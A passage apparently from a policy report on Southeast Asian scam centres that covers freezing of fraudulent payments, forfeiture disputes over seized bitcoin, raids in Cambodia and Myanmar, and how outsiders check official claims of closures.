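| Between two banks | The sending bank, through the Swift network | Until the receiving bank credits the money |
| Mule account | The mule's bank | Minutes in some networks, days in others |
| Exchange account | The exchange | Until the launderer withdraws the coins, perhaps the same day |
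| Private wallet holding stablecoins | The company that issues the coin | As long as the coins stay there |
| Private wallet holding bitcoin | Whoever has the private key, the secret code that moves the coins | As long as the coins stay there |

Most international bank transfers travel as messages over Swift, and a bank that suspects fraud can use the network to halt a payment in progress. Once the receiving bank has credited the money, the sending bank can only ask for it back, as Swift's *Stop and Recall API* explains. Banks have almost no time to halt an instant payment.

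Fraudsters increasingly ask victims to buy cryptocurrency themselves and send it to a wallet. The money then bypasses mule accounts, where banks have the best opportunity to intervene. The victim's own bank sees only a transfer to a legitimate exchange.

### I-GRIP and the anti-scam centres

Police can't order a bank in another country to hold a payment, but INTERPOL's Global Rapid Intervention of Payments (I-GRIP) lets them request help quickly. They send the payment details through INTERPOL's network, which links 196 countries, and police in the receiving country ask the bank to hold the money. INTERPOL tested an early version during an anti-fraud operation, HAECHI-II, according to its *Financial crime initiatives*, and launched I-GRIP in 2022.

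I-GRIP transmits the request to freeze funds, but the freeze depends on local law. Payment Expert (2025) reports that Gibraltar's financial intelligence unit, which examines reports of suspicious transactions, combines I-GRIP requests with its own power to suspend funds. A country without such a power may receive a request in minutes and still be unable to act on it. FATF's revised standards now require countries to be able to suspend payments rapidly.

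The largest recovery that INTERPOL has described in detail involved a commodity firm in Singapore. On 15 July 2024 the firm received an email that appeared to come from a supplier and asked for payment into a new account in Timor-Leste. The sender's address differed slightly from the supplier's real one. The firm sent $42.3 million on 19 July and learned of the fraud on 23 July, when the real supplier complained that it had not been paid.

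Singapore's police contacted Timor-Leste through I-GRIP that day. Within two days they had confirmation that the authorities there had withheld $39 million. Investigators in Timor-Leste later arrested seven suspects and recovered more than $2 million. INTERPOL's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam* (2024) credits the speed of the response. But the fraudsters had already had four days to move the money, so luck also helped. They may have found it hard to move so much out of a small banking system without attracting questions.

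Singapore's request came from its Anti-Scam Centre, a police unit that works directly with banks. Hong Kong has a similar unit, the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre. FRONTIER+ links the two units, and officers in each can ask a local bank to block an account without first writing to its head office.

### One deepfake payment that police stopped

The two centres worked together on a deepfake fraud case in March 2025. A finance director at a multinational company in Singapore received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer, then joined a Zoom call with a deepfake of the chief executive. The director transferred about $499,000 to a local account. When the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million, the director became suspicious and contacted the bank.

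The bank alerted the Anti-Scam Centre, which found that the money had already moved to Hong Kong. Officers there withheld it, and Singapore's police announced in April that the two centres had recovered the full amount.

Arup lost about fifty times as much to a similar video call, and nobody has announced that the firm got any of it back. Its employee sent the money to accounts in Hong Kong, so police there could have frozen it without help from another country. But he discovered the fraud only after a week of transfers, which gave the fraudsters days to empty the accounts.

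The comparison suggests that early discovery can matter more than good relations between police forces, though it covers only two cases, and whoever robbed Arup may also have had a better laundering network. In Singapore, the second demand made the director suspicious, and that probably did more to save the money than anything the police could have done a week later.

### Freezing stablecoins

Stablecoins are easier to freeze than bitcoin because a company controls them. Tether and Circle, the largest issuers, can stop any wallet from moving their coins. Tether can also cancel frozen coins and issue replacements to the authorities. In November 2023 it froze about $225 million linked to a trafficking and romance-scam syndicate in South-East Asia, and in June 2025 American prosecutors asked a court to order the forfeiture of about the same amount in Tether's coins.

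Police have to identify the right wallet before the stablecoins can be frozen, and launderers can exchange the coins for bitcoin in the meantime. Police also depend on a private company, often in another country, which may ask for a court order.

INTERPOL's results suggest that police still stop far more money in banks than in cryptocurrency wallets. During HAECHI VI, an operation by 40 countries and territories between April and August 2025, police blocked over 68,000 bank accounts and froze nearly 400 wallets. They recovered only about $16 million from wallets, according to INTERPOL's *USD 439 million recovered in global financial crime operation* (2025). INTERPOL's *USD 257 million seized in global police crackdown against online scams* (2024) reports that police in an earlier operation intercepted $135 million in ordinary currency and $2 million in cryptocurrency. By contrast, cryptocurrency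 investment fraud made up about a third of the losses Americans reported to the FBI in 2024.

Police get the fastest help where money has to pass through a few regulated companies. A bank can lose its licence if it ignores fraud, and a stablecoin issuer needs access to the American financial system. A private trader who swaps cash for cryptocurrency in Phnom Penh has much less to lose by ignoring a foreign request. Compute may be a similar chokepoint for AI developers, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

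### How much money comes back

For single payments, police sometimes recover almost everything:

| Payment | Sent | Stopped or recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore to Timor-Leste, 2024 | $42.3 million | About $41 million (97%) |
| South Korea to Dubai, 2025 | $3.91 million | All |
| Singapore to Hong Kong (deepfake), 2025 | $499,000 | All |
| Arup, 2024 | About $25 million | None announced |

These successes come from police announcements, and police are more likely to announce successes than failures. Finextra's *Sibos* reports that an INTERPOL officer could not give a conference any statistics on how often countries use I-GRIP, so outsiders can't tell how many requests fail. All four victims were companies that made large transfers, and a pensioner's loss of $10,000 is less likely to prompt a search across two countries.

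Results for whole populations look much worse. In Operation First Light 2026, police from 97 countries and territories identified more than 142,000 victims and intercepted $293 million in three and a half months, or about $2,060 per victim. At the 2025 rate, Americans alone would have reported about $6 billion in losses to the FBI in that time. The amount intercepted worldwide is less than 5 per cent of that figure and about 0.2 per cent of GASA's estimate of losses in 42 markets over a similar period.

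Neither percentage is a true recovery rate, because INTERPOL does not publish the losses in the cases its members worked on, and some of the money may come from older crimes. The FBI does publish a rate for its own emergency freezes. In 2024 it tried to freeze about $848 million and succeeded with 66 per cent of it. But it tried in only about 3,000 cases, and the money it froze equalled 3.4 per cent of all losses reported that year.

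Jürgen Stock, then INTERPOL's secretary general, said in 2024 that only 2 to 3 per cent of illicit money is tracked and returned to victims, the Free Press Journal reported. His figure covers drugs, arms and other illegal trade as well as fraud, so it offers little support for the estimates above.

Official totals can also make recoveries look larger than they are. After North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026, American authorities reported recovering $2.9 billion. This sum combines frozen, seized and returned assets, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026), but Binance can spend only the returned portion.

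### Forfeiture and the victims' place in the queue

A freeze stops money from moving, but prosecutors need forfeiture, also called confiscation, to transfer ownership to the state. American prosecutors can bring a civil case against the property itself and try to prove that it came from crime or was used in money laundering. They don't need to convict anyone, which is useful when the suspect is abroad. FATF's revised standards require countries to allow confiscation without a conviction.

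Victims in the United States can seek a share of seized property in two ways. They can claim in court that some of it is theirs, which usually means tracing their own payments to it. Or they can wait until the government wins and then apply to the Justice Department for compensation, called remission, which it grants at its discretion. Remission is easier for victims who cannot trace their money.

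Returning stolen money can also be slow, and victims may get little back. The founders of OneCoin sold a fake cryptocurrency between 2014 and 2019, but the Justice Department did not open remission to their victims until April 2026. About $40 million was available, or about 1% of the $4 billion fraud, according to The Block's *US Justice Department opens claims for victims of $4 billion OneCoin fraud* (2026).

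### The Prince Group bitcoin

The largest forfeiture case in American history concerns 127,271 bitcoin that prosecutors link to Chen Zhi, the Prince Group founder whom Cambodia sent to China. The bitcoin were worth about $15 billion when the U.S. Department of Justice announced the case in October 2025 and roughly $9 billion in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that Chen put money from fraud into LuBian, a bitcoin-mining business that ran computers to earn new coins. These coins had no earlier owner, which made them attractive for laundering.

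An unknown hacker took the coins from LuBian in December 2020, according to court filings by Chen's and LuBian's representatives. The coins then sat almost untouched until the middle of 2024, when someone moved them to new wallets. The American government has never explained how it got the coins. Bloomberg's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) quotes a former prosecutor who says disclosure could compromise future investigations.

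China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center has accused the United States of leading the 2020 theft. Bloomberg's *China Accuses US of Orchestrating $13 Billion Bitcoin Hack* (2025) reports the center's argument that ordinary criminals would not have left the coins alone for so long. This is weak evidence, since ordinary criminals might also wait if such famous coins were hard to sell. But the American silence leaves the accusation without a direct answer.

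Chen also wants the coins, and in March 2026 his lawyers asked the judge to dismiss the case and make the government explain the seizure. Prosecutors replied that he had no standing. In June they asked the judge to order Chen and Prince Group to answer written questions, according to MLex's *US asks judge to order Prince Group, founder to respond* (2026).

Another group of claimants has court judgments against Iran for sponsoring terrorism. They argue that LuBian mined the coins in Iran with the regime's backing. Prosecutors say the coins have only a tenuous link to Iran, but a New York federal court has allowed hundreds of people injured in the September 11 attacks to pursue their claims (Setty, 2026, *Judge Says 9/11 Claimants Can Pursue Alleged Iranian Bitcoin*).

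The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) found that the Justice Department quickly rejected claims on behalf of hundreds of scam victims, often because the victims had not linked their losses to these coins. Daniel Thornburgh, one of the victims' lawyers, spent a week in Cambodia interviewing former scam workers but came back without the documents he needed.

Some victims' money may have no link to the seized coins. The Brooklyn network in the indictment took money from its 250 victims between May 2021 and August 2022, according to the timeline in Caixin Global's *The Downfall of the Cyber Kingpin Behind the $15 Billion Bitcoin Seizure* (2026). The coins had stopped moving months before then, so they can't include these victims' money. Prosecutors therefore need evidence of earlier fraud to connect the coins with Chen's alleged crimes.

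Victims' lawyers fear that the government will put the coins into the Strategic Bitcoin Reserve, President Trump's national stockpile. The rejections don't prove that it will, because the department could still compensate victims through remission after winning the case, but it has not publicly committed to doing so. In a separate cryptocurrency case, it argued that victims did not deserve to recover the money because they had handed it over voluntarily, even if someone had deceived them. By that reasoning, hardly any investment fraud victim could claim as an owner.

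### The Qian Zhimin bitcoin

Britain holds about 61,000 bitcoin from Qian Zhimin, who ran a large investment fraud in China. Her fraud was not AI-enabled, but the case shows how two governments handle stolen money after helping each other secure a conviction.

Between 2014 and 2017, Qian's company took in nearly 40.4 billion yuan ($6 billion) for fraudulent investment products. More than 102,000 people lost a total of 19.9 billion yuan ($2.9 billion), according to Yicai Global's *Tianjin Court to Hear USD5 Billion Crypto Asset Confiscation Case* (2026). Qian used some of the money to buy bitcoin and stored more than 70,000 coins in a wallet on a laptop. She fled China with the laptop and reached Britain under a false identity, leaving an associate to collect the laptop from Thailand, according to the sentencing remarks in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Rex v Zhimin Qian and Seng Ling*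 (2025).

British police arrested her in April 2024. Chinese police helped with the investigation, and both sides called their cooperation crucial to her guilty plea. Caixin Global (2025) describes the cooperation as "unprecedented". In November 2025 an English judge sentenced her to 11 years and 8 months in prison.

By then the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, had started a civil case to recover the coins. Under section 281 of the Proceeds of Crime Act, victims can claim a share if they prove that they own some of the property. Ownership is hard to prove for an investor whose yuan went into a common pool before Qian bought bitcoin with part of it. Caixin Global (2025) reports that the cost of an English lawsuit has also shut out tens of thousands of people. About 16,000 others are claiming a share.

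They have good reason to persist. In mid-October 2026 the coins were worth about $5.1 billion, some $2.2 billion more than the investors' total losses. If victims own the coins, they could share the increase and might recover about $1.75 for each dollar they lost. If they are only owed their losses, the increase goes to someone else.

On 12 October 2026 the High Court in London ruled that Chinese law governs the victims' claims. Caixin reported that they might now recover at most their original investment plus interest. The judge did not decide who owns the coins, and the court will hold further hearings on whether the victims can prove an interest in them. The claimants must choose between appealing and withdrawing, according to Caixin's *6万枚比特币追索案再起波澜 四方博弈如何收场* (2026).

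Two weeks before the ruling, a court in Tianjin had accepted an application to confiscate the same coins. Chinese prosecutors want everything Qian gained from the fraud, including the increase in value, except what must legally be returned to investors. EconoTimes' *Tianjin Court Accepts Petition Seeking Confiscation of 61,896 Bitcoin (BTC) in Britain* (2026) reports that victims have six months from 13 October to join the case, but those who do not join keep their right to compensation.

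A Tianjin judgment cannot transfer coins that Britain controls. Under the UN convention on organised crime, a state should give priority to returning confiscated money when another state requests it for victims, but only as far as its own law allows. British prosecutors have proposed a compensation scheme and told the court that Chinese authorities could administer payments. The scheme could let the British Treasury keep much of the money, according to a Financial Times report cited by the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025).

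The two governments are not openly fighting over the coins and may still agree on how to divide them. But their interests differ from those of the victims, who gain most if neither state keeps the increase in the coins' value. The Timor-Leste payment did not raise this problem, because one company had lost a known sum and the frozen money was worth no more than that.

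## Raids on scam centres and how outsiders check the results

Stopping a scam centre from calling more people takes a raid by whoever controls the site, even if earlier victims recover their money. South-East Asian governments have reported hundreds of raids since early 2025. Outsiders have good reason to check these reports, because some of the forces that announce closures have also protected the compounds.

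### How a crackdown runs

Some of the best intelligence comes from workers inside a centre, who take a great risk by sending it. A Taiwanese man held in Myanmar tried to email his location to police in Taiwan, and later told charities that his captors had put him in a cage and made him stand handcuffed in the sun for hours each day (Hogan, Fankhauser and Fell, *Scam centres growing ‘exponentially’ despite Myanmar crackdown*, 2026).

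The police then have to keep the raid secret, and they often fail. Cambodia's state news agency, AKP, reports in *Cambodia Clears 624 Online Scam Sites, Says No Scam Compounds Remain* (2026) that Cambodian forces went to 793 suspected sites between July 2025 and August 2026 and found 169 of them, about one in five, already abandoned. Some operators may have left because of raids nearby rather than a tip-off.

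During a raid, officers need to secure phones, computers and account books before the staff can wipe or hide them. The officers may then have little time to use this evidence, as the 36-hour deadline in Manila showed.

Officers are also supposed to find out which workers are trafficking victims. For *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026), Amnesty International interviewed 73 survivors of Cambodian compounds and found that the authorities had not screened any of them or recognised any as victims. If screening were routine, at least a few of the 73 should have been screened, even though they were not a random sample.

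After a raid, most foreign workers go home, sometimes before anyone has taken a statement that could help convict the owners. Few face trial in the host state. By 20 August 2026 Cambodia had detained nearly 30,000 suspects and was holding 3,477 of them, about 12 per cent, in pre-trial detention.

Finally, someone has to keep the site closed. The Philippine commission against organised crime turned the Manila compound into its own offices, so no scam operator can move back in. In Myanmar, the anti-trafficking group Global Alms flew drones over nine compounds that had emptied and found people at all of them. *Как из пустого поля за несколько месяцев вырастает мошеннический комплекс* (SecurityLab, 2026), an article on a Russian technology news site that draws on BBC reporting, describes the flights.

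### Cambodia's campaign and its April deadline

Cambodia began its current crackdown in July 2025 with a directive that threatened to dismiss officials who failed to stop scam centres. It later set up the Commission for Combating Online Scams, which the prime minister chairs. Gil reports that the commission has members from 25 ministries and can call on the police and armed forces nationwide.

In early 2026 the government said it hoped to close every online scam centre by the end of April. Parliament passed a law in March with sentences of up to life in prison.

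The government missed its deadline. By the end of April, Amnesty International had identified 86 compounds and found evidence that the state had intervened at only 24 of them, according to Khaosod English's *Cambodia vowed to fire officials who failed to stop scam centres* (2026). It had identified 53 a year earlier. Some of the newly identified compounds may have already existed then, so the increase does not prove that the industry grew.

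ABC's *Two thirds of scam compounds bypassed in Cambodia's crackdown, Amnesty finds* (2026) reports that Cambodia's government rejected Amnesty's report and said it had targeted more than 250 operations. Both counts could be right, because police could have raided 250 flats, offices and small compounds without raiding most of the sites on Amnesty's list.

On 27 August, Chhay Sinarith, the senior minister who runs the commission's secretariat, told nearly 50 representatives of foreign missions and international organisations that no scam compounds remained in Cambodia. Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026) shows that the official figures kept rising after that.

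| Official Cambodian count since July 2025 | To 20 August 2026 (AKP) | To October 2026 (Xinhua) |
|---|---|---|
| Scam locations raided | 624 | 972 |
| Foreigners deported | 58,266, including 22,045 directly involved in scams | 23,760 |
| Suspects in pre-trial detention | 3,477 | 5,032 |
| Casino licences revoked | 18 | 18 |

The later deportation total is lower, probably because it covers only people the authorities linked directly to scams. The 972 locations may also include abandoned ones, in which case the comparable August figure is 793. Even so, the commission added at least 179 locations in a little over two months after announcing that no compounds were left.

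The new raids may have been on small sites, since Chhay Sinarith said in August that some groups had moved into guesthouses, condominiums, vehicles and coffee shops. The commission can therefore explain the raids without withdrawing its claim. But a flat used by a group of fraudsters is still a scam centre, and the government had promised to close all of them.

Some independent evidence supports the claim that large compounds have closed. Blue Dragon, a charity in Vietnam that helps trafficking victims, reported a drastic fall in calls for help, and its founder had no doubt that some Cambodian compounds had shut. But Mark Taylor, who used to run an anti-trafficking programme in Cambodia, called confidence in the government's wider claim "severely misplaced" and pointed to continued recruitment of foreign workers. ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026) quotes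 both men.

Amnesty's count doesn't settle the disagreement, because it ended four months before the August announcement. It shows that Cambodia missed its April target, but the police may have raided many of the remaining compounds over the summer.

The official figures do not separate organisers from callers. By August the authorities had arrested 15 senior officials and officers, including a deputy prosecutor and a deputy commissioner of the Phnom Penh police. The Star's *The masterminds are abroad* (2026) reports that Cambodia's top anti-scam official said in June that the organisers were abroad. That may be true of many owners, but they also had protection inside Cambodia. Amnesty International's *Official Business* (2026) identified police officers and soldiers who had worked as guards, or trained or supervised guards, at more than 20 compounds.

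### Myanmar's border compounds

Myanmar's military government shares control of the Thai border with several armed groups. The Karen Border Guard Force, a militia allied with the military, has its headquarters at Shwe Kokko and now calls itself the Karen National Army. American and European sanctions notices say it protects KK Park and most other scam compounds along the border. Further south, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, another militia allied with the military, holds the area around several newer compounds. Both militias deny protecting scam centres. The Karen National Union, a rebel group, is fighting the military and its allies for parts of the same region.

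In February 2025 Thailand cut electricity, internet and fuel supplies to five border areas. China also pressed for action, and in the following weeks the militias and authorities released about 7,000 workers, most of them Chinese. AFP's *Myanmar scam centres using Musk’s Starlink booming despite crackdown* (2025) reports that construction at several compounds resumed within weeks. In satellite images from March to September, AFP saw dozens of buildings being built or altered in KK Park alone.

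The military then raided KK Park. State media announced the raid on 20 October 2025, and officials later said soldiers had detained over 2,000 people and seized 30 terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Thousands of workers fled amid reports that soldiers were coming. According to The Irrawaddy's *Myanmar* (2025), the military initially claimed it had found no evidence of criminal activity.

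Over the next three months, the military reported the demolition of the entire compound. Outside observers could check parts of this.

| Official count of buildings demolished at KK Park | Outside evidence |
|---|---|
| 101 by 9 November 2025 | AFP images from about that time: 22 destroyed, some 80 damaged or probably damaged |
| First wave of demolition complete | Centre for Information Resilience: 31 flattened, at least 78 partly damaged |
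| 413 by 13 December 2025 | Images from 4 December: most buildings wholly or partly intact |
| All 635 by 9 January 2026 | An investigator in July 2026: KK Park still standing and operating |

The outside evidence supports the early official count. *Investigation into the destruction of KK Park II*, by Myanmar Witness, a project of the Centre for Information Resilience, confirmed damage or destruction at 109 buildings by 23 November, slightly more than the military had announced two weeks earlier. The military called these buildings "demolished", but most were still partly standing. Kinetz (2025), in *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams*, quotes an investigator who thought rebuilding was still possible.

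AFP's images contradict a state newspaper's November report that all the buildings were being demolished. The images showed no apparent destruction in the central section, which the operators had extensively developed in the preceding months, according to Myanmar Now's *Images show Myanmar scam hub largely standing despite crackdown*.

Official reports on Shwe Kokko contradict each other. On 26 July 2026 a government team blew up a 17-storey building, the last of 77 on its list. Local media reported that no building used for fraud was left in the area, according to 中国侨网's *缅甸妙瓦底，拆除77栋电诈网赌建筑* (2026). In November, state media announced that teams had destroyed 90 per cent of the six-storey buildings and 30 per cent of the five-storey ones used for fraud and gambling there. Either the July list was incomplete or fraudsters had taken over more buildings since. According to Burma News International's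 *Myanmar junta claims it demolished nearly 60 cyber scam buildings*, a resident had already said in June that the teams were knocking down long-abandoned shells and avoiding active sites.

The result was different when the Karen National Union captured another compound, Shunda Park. Its forces stormed the site on 21 November 2025 and found about 3,000 people working there. They collected 604 mobile phones, along with computers and bank cards, and gave them to the Thai authorities. The FBI sent staff to help examine the devices and interview workers. Investigators identified two alleged ringleaders, Huang Xingshan and Jiang Wen Jie, whom police later arrested in Thailand.

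Myanmar state television showed a steamroller crushing rows of computers taken in the military's raids, though a state newspaper insisted that the authorities had properly collected all the evidence. The Karen National Union has its own reasons to embarrass the military, but foreign investigators have been able to examine what it seized.

### What satellite images can show

Satellite images are the best evidence of construction and demolition in places that outsiders can't visit. Nathan Ruser of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute maps the built-up area of known compounds every April and May. His images have a resolution of 10 metres, enough to make out individual buildings but not people. Clouds can hide a site for days, and an intact roof may cover a wrecked interior.

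The images also can't show what a building is for, and inspectors checking data centres under an AI agreement would have the same problem. The International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking charity, combined its images with data on roads and internet connections and identified at least 25 suspected scam compounds near Myawaddy, the main border town, that had appeared or expanded considerably in the first half of 2026. It had information about people inside some of them but had not yet interviewed anyone who had escaped from the new sites, so a few might not be scam compounds.

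### Internet, electricity and job advertisements

Internet records can show whether a supposedly closed compound is still active. The charity found Starlink terminals in use at 13 of its 25 sites, even though SpaceX had cut off about 2,500 terminals in Myanmar in October 2025. One worker told Kinetz that three of his company's terminals had stopped working but a fourth still did.

National figures are harder to interpret. Starlink ranked 56th among Myanmar's internet providers in late April 2025 and first by early July. The timing fits a move by scam centres to satellite internet after Thailand cut the cables, but the ranking also includes ordinary customers in a country at war.

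Little or no detectable internet activity at a site does not prove that it has closed. In March 2026 Thai authorities found hidden internet cables under the Moei River to the Myanmar side, which Myanmar Witness' *Scam Compounds in Myanmar* (2026) traced to a spot near Huanya Park. Electricity data has the same weakness, because compounds can use generators and some have installed solar panels.

Job advertisements can show where scam companies are hiring and whom they plan to defraud. Red Star News's *妙瓦底电诈园区死灰复燃* (2026) counted more than 9,300 advertisements from the Myawaddy area after the crackdown. One was for 100 jobs at a "new centre", paying about 20,000 baht ($600) a month. But a company can post the same vacancy many times, and some vacancies are traps for trafficking victims, so nobody can convert the total into a number of workers.

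### Cryptocurrency and reported losses

Cryptocurrency records can show that money still reaches a fraud group after a government says it has closed the group's compound. To link the money to a building, investigators usually need a seized phone or ledger. For example, Chainalysis found a drop in payments at Chinese New Year, which points to a region but doesn't show whether the money was going to Cambodia or Myanmar. A handful of private companies do most of this analysis, and Lucente notes that official crime statistics rarely include it.

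Crackdowns are ultimately meant to reduce losses in victim states. The FBI's total for losses rose by 26 per cent in 2025, the year of the releases on the Thai border and the KK Park raid, so the early crackdowns did not stop American losses from growing. But the KK Park raid came in October, and many of Cambodia's raids came in 2026, so the 2025 figures can't measure the effect of either. Even if losses fell later, it would be hard to credit one country's raids, because victims seldom know where the caller was.

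### Testimony and official visits

Former workers can describe things that satellite images can't show, such as who gave orders and whether guards wore police uniforms. For years, survivors of Cambodian compounds said they had met police and soldiers inside, but Amnesty couldn't independently confirm this until October 2026. Former workers' information also goes out of date, since someone who left in March can't say whether the compound was open in August. Some may play down how willingly they took part.

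Visits by foreign officials provide first-hand evidence, but the host usually chooses the site. In December 2025 prosecutors and investigators from several countries went with UN staff to a raided centre in Phnom Penh. They could confirm that police had raided that building, but not what was happening in other buildings. The diplomats who heard Cambodia's August announcement were at a foreign ministry briefing, not an inspection.

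The Thai army bombed and occupied a compound at O'Smach, Cambodia, during border fighting in December 2025, and reporters later visited and photographed the fraud operation's rooms (Reuters, *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns*, 2026). The photographs are good evidence of what the building had been used for, but Thailand had a military reason to present its target as a criminal base, so their visit was hardly neutral.

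### Where the scam operations went

KK Park had up to 25,000 workers before the raid. Thailand's military said about 1,500, or 6 per cent of that number, had left through official channels by December 2025. Even if none of the 2,000 people Myanmar detained were among those 1,500, most of the workforce was unaccounted for.

Many of them seem to have gone back to work nearby. One Filipina told Kinetz that her company had moved dozens of staff, with their computers and Wi-Fi equipment, to Huanya Park to quickly resume a gold investment scam aimed at older American men. More than 200 African workers went to a compound called Apollo. Another worker heard that most of the people who passed through his compound had gone on to Cambodia, Mauritius and mainland Africa.

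Operators have also moved deeper into Myanmar. DVB's *Exodus in Karen State's Shwe Kokko as Chinese-run cyber scams relocate* (2026) reports that Chinese fraudsters were leaving for Payathonzu, about 231 kilometres south of Myawaddy. Soldiers and militiamen at three checkpoints reportedly collected at least 100,000 baht (about $3,000) for each Chinese national. The crackdown therefore made business more expensive, but some of the extra money went to the forces that were supposed to be enforcing it.

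Such a move can do much of its harm to workers. Ruser said that remote compounds depend more on trafficked labour because few willing workers live nearby, and that they use more torture and provide less medical care. The UN's migration agency reported in July 2026 that trafficking into scam centres was increasing (Shelton, 2026, *UN says online scam center trafficking is skyrocketing*). Trafficking can be increasing even though Blue Dragon receives fewer calls about Cambodia, because recruiters may be sending people elsewhere.

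The evidence of movement to other continents is weaker. In February 2026, INTERPOL announced 651 arrests over online scams in 16 African countries, but many of the suspects may have belonged to local groups with no connection to South-East Asia.

The victims may be changing too. Red Star News reports that the Myawaddy compounds used to defraud mostly Chinese people. Of the job advertisements it counted, about 83.7 per cent specified American targets and 13.6 per cent specified targets in the EU. Chinese enforcement could explain such a shift, since defrauding Americans is less likely to attract Chinese police. But there is no comparable count of advertisements from before the crackdown, and Americans were already losing billions to these scams.

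### Whether AI makes large centres unnecessary

In a big compound, managers can supervise hundreds of callers and house people who speak many languages. With AI translation and machine-written messages, a smaller team could do the same work. Amerhauser and Goodwin observe that a scam needs little more than a worker with an internet connection, and that worker can be almost anywhere.

Some operators are moving to smaller sites, such as guesthouses and coffee shops in Cambodia. Jason Tower, an analyst at the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, also describes mobile camps in the Myanmar jungle with temporary buildings, generators and satellite internet. One advertisement for displaced KK Park workers appeared to offer remote work from Myawaddy. Police pressure is enough to explain these changes without AI, because compounds are the easiest targets for raids. Small centres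 in Brazil and Nigeria also developed without needing AI.

The new construction in Myanmar suggests that operators still want large workforces. Many of the 25 suspected compounds have long dormitory blocks that could house hundreds of people. Myanmar Witness found that compounds were recruiting "AI models", apparently people who appear on camera behind a generated face. AP's *Story of Kerala Man Trafficked to AI-Integrated Scam Centre in Myanmar* (2026) reports that an Indian man trafficked to a centre that had adopted AI still had to make each of his many victims fall in love within four days. So far, AI seems to have made workers more productive without replacing them. Nobody has measured by how much, which matters because a group that needs only ten people would be much harder to find than one that needs a thousand.

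### Why arrest totals are a poor measure of success

Arrest totals can rise because police are working harder or because there are more fraudsters to catch. Cambodia's count of suspects awaiting trial grew by about 1,550 between late August and the end of October 2026. Prosecutors may finally have been bringing serious cases, or far more people may still have been running scams than the August announcement implied.

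The totals also count an easily replaced caller the same as the owner of a compound, without whom the group may lose its money, contacts and protection. If Cambodia published the rank each of its 5,032 detainees held, outsiders could learn more than they can from the total.

The scam industry can grow even when police make many arrests. Since 2023 Myanmar has handed over more than 59,000 suspects from its northern border region to China. Chinese authorities say this campaign destroyed the four families who dominated fraud in Kokang, a district on the Chinese border, so the arrests may well have achieved a great deal there. But compounds multiplied on the Thai border. C4ADS, an American research group, found construction or expansion at 14 of 21 known compounds in Myawaddy township during 2025.

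A better test would follow the same sites and people over time. Investigators could check whether a raided compound was still empty six months later, how many of its managers a court had convicted, and whether its workers had gone home or to another centre. In Cambodia, they could start with Amnesty's list of 86 compounds. Unannounced visits to all of them would be far better than another arrest total for testing the claim that none remain.

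## Why host states cooperate or refuse

Cambodia tolerated scam compounds for years, then detained nearly 30,000 suspects in little more than a year. Its police can't have become that much more capable so quickly. A host state may fail to act because it lacks the means, because its officials earn money from the centres, or because its government gains by choosing which centres to close and which suspects to hand over. Each problem needs a different remedy. Training helps a police force that lacks skills but achieves little if its commanders take bribes.

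### States that lack the means

Madagascar is the clearest example of a host state without enough resources to act against fraud compounds. Three Brazilians told FBI agents that they had answered job advertisements, ended up in Cambodian compounds, and then moved to Antananarivo, the Malagasy capital, in May 2026 because of Cambodia's war with Thailand. *US indicts Malaysian national after Madagascar scam operation uncovered* (Greig, 2026) reports that an FBI team arrived in August, visited 13 compounds with the local police and gained access to more than 3,000 devices.

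Tahindro Prospero Ranaivoson, who directs international judicial cooperation at Madagascar's justice ministry, said such cooperation gave his country access to world-class investigative skills and that sending prisoners home relieved overcrowded jails. allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026), which carries his interview with Radio France Internationale, reports that the Chinese prisoners faced sentences of two to ten years, to be served in China. Madagascar's courts could therefore convict people, but the country lacked investigators and prison space.

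Myanmar's military government depends on the militias that hold the land around most of the border compounds. When rebels drove the army from its bases in Myawaddy in April 2024, the Karen National Army helped it return. If the army cut off that militia's income, it could lose the town again.

Cambodia's government controls almost all its territory and has shown that it can raid hundreds of sites. It is probably weaker at building cases against owners, whose money passes through companies in several countries. That weakness may help explain why so few organisers face trial, but not why large compounds stayed open for years.

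### Officials who profit

A scam compound needs land, electricity, visas and protection, and people with influence can profit from supplying each. The United States Institute of Peace, a research body that Congress founded, estimated in 2024 that scam centres in Cambodia took in more than $12.5 billion a year, which is more than a quarter of the country's official economic output. Much of the money leaves Cambodia, but even a small share could buy a lot of protection.

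Some of the alleged protectors are prominent. In September 2024 the United States sanctioned Ly Yong Phat, a Cambodian senator and businessman, over forced labour in scam centres at his O'Smach resort. Cambodia's government called the sanctions politically motivated. Amnesty's evidence about police officers and soldiers working at compounds suggests that protection came from people on site as well as from politicians.

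In Myanmar, armed groups protect scam compounds. The US Treasury said in May 2025 that the Karen National Army leased land to criminal groups, sold them electricity and provided security at compounds. The militia denies protecting scam centres. If the Treasury is right, closing a compound would deprive the militia of income from rent, electricity sales and security work.

Nobody has published similar evidence about Madagascar. American prosecutors say the authorities there released some of the alleged Chinese ringleaders before the FBI could interview them, and some suspects had entered the country by giving false reasons for their stay. Bribery could explain both, but the authorities may have released the ringleaders because the evidence was weak, and overworked border officers may have missed the false reasons.

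### Governments that choose their cases

A government that tolerates scam centres can still gain from an occasional crackdown. Myanmar's military announced its raid on KK Park on 20 October 2025, six days before South-East Asian leaders met in Kuala Lumpur and about two months before an election it wanted foreign governments to recognise. The raid produced pictures of soldiers and seized equipment, but other compounds nearby stayed open.

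Suspects are also useful to a government because several states may want them. Madagascar sent many of its Chinese suspects to China before American investigators had finished their work. According to Greig, the US Justice Department said its officers were "stymied" when they tried to interview suspects. According to the American indictment, 400 people were arrested, including 40 Chinese leaders of the operation.

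Madagascar could have made this decision either to please China or because it lacked the resources to handle the suspects itself. Most of them were Chinese, and deportees are usually sent to their home country. China had also sent a police team and was ready to take prisoners whom Madagascar had little room to hold.

### Two theories of compliance

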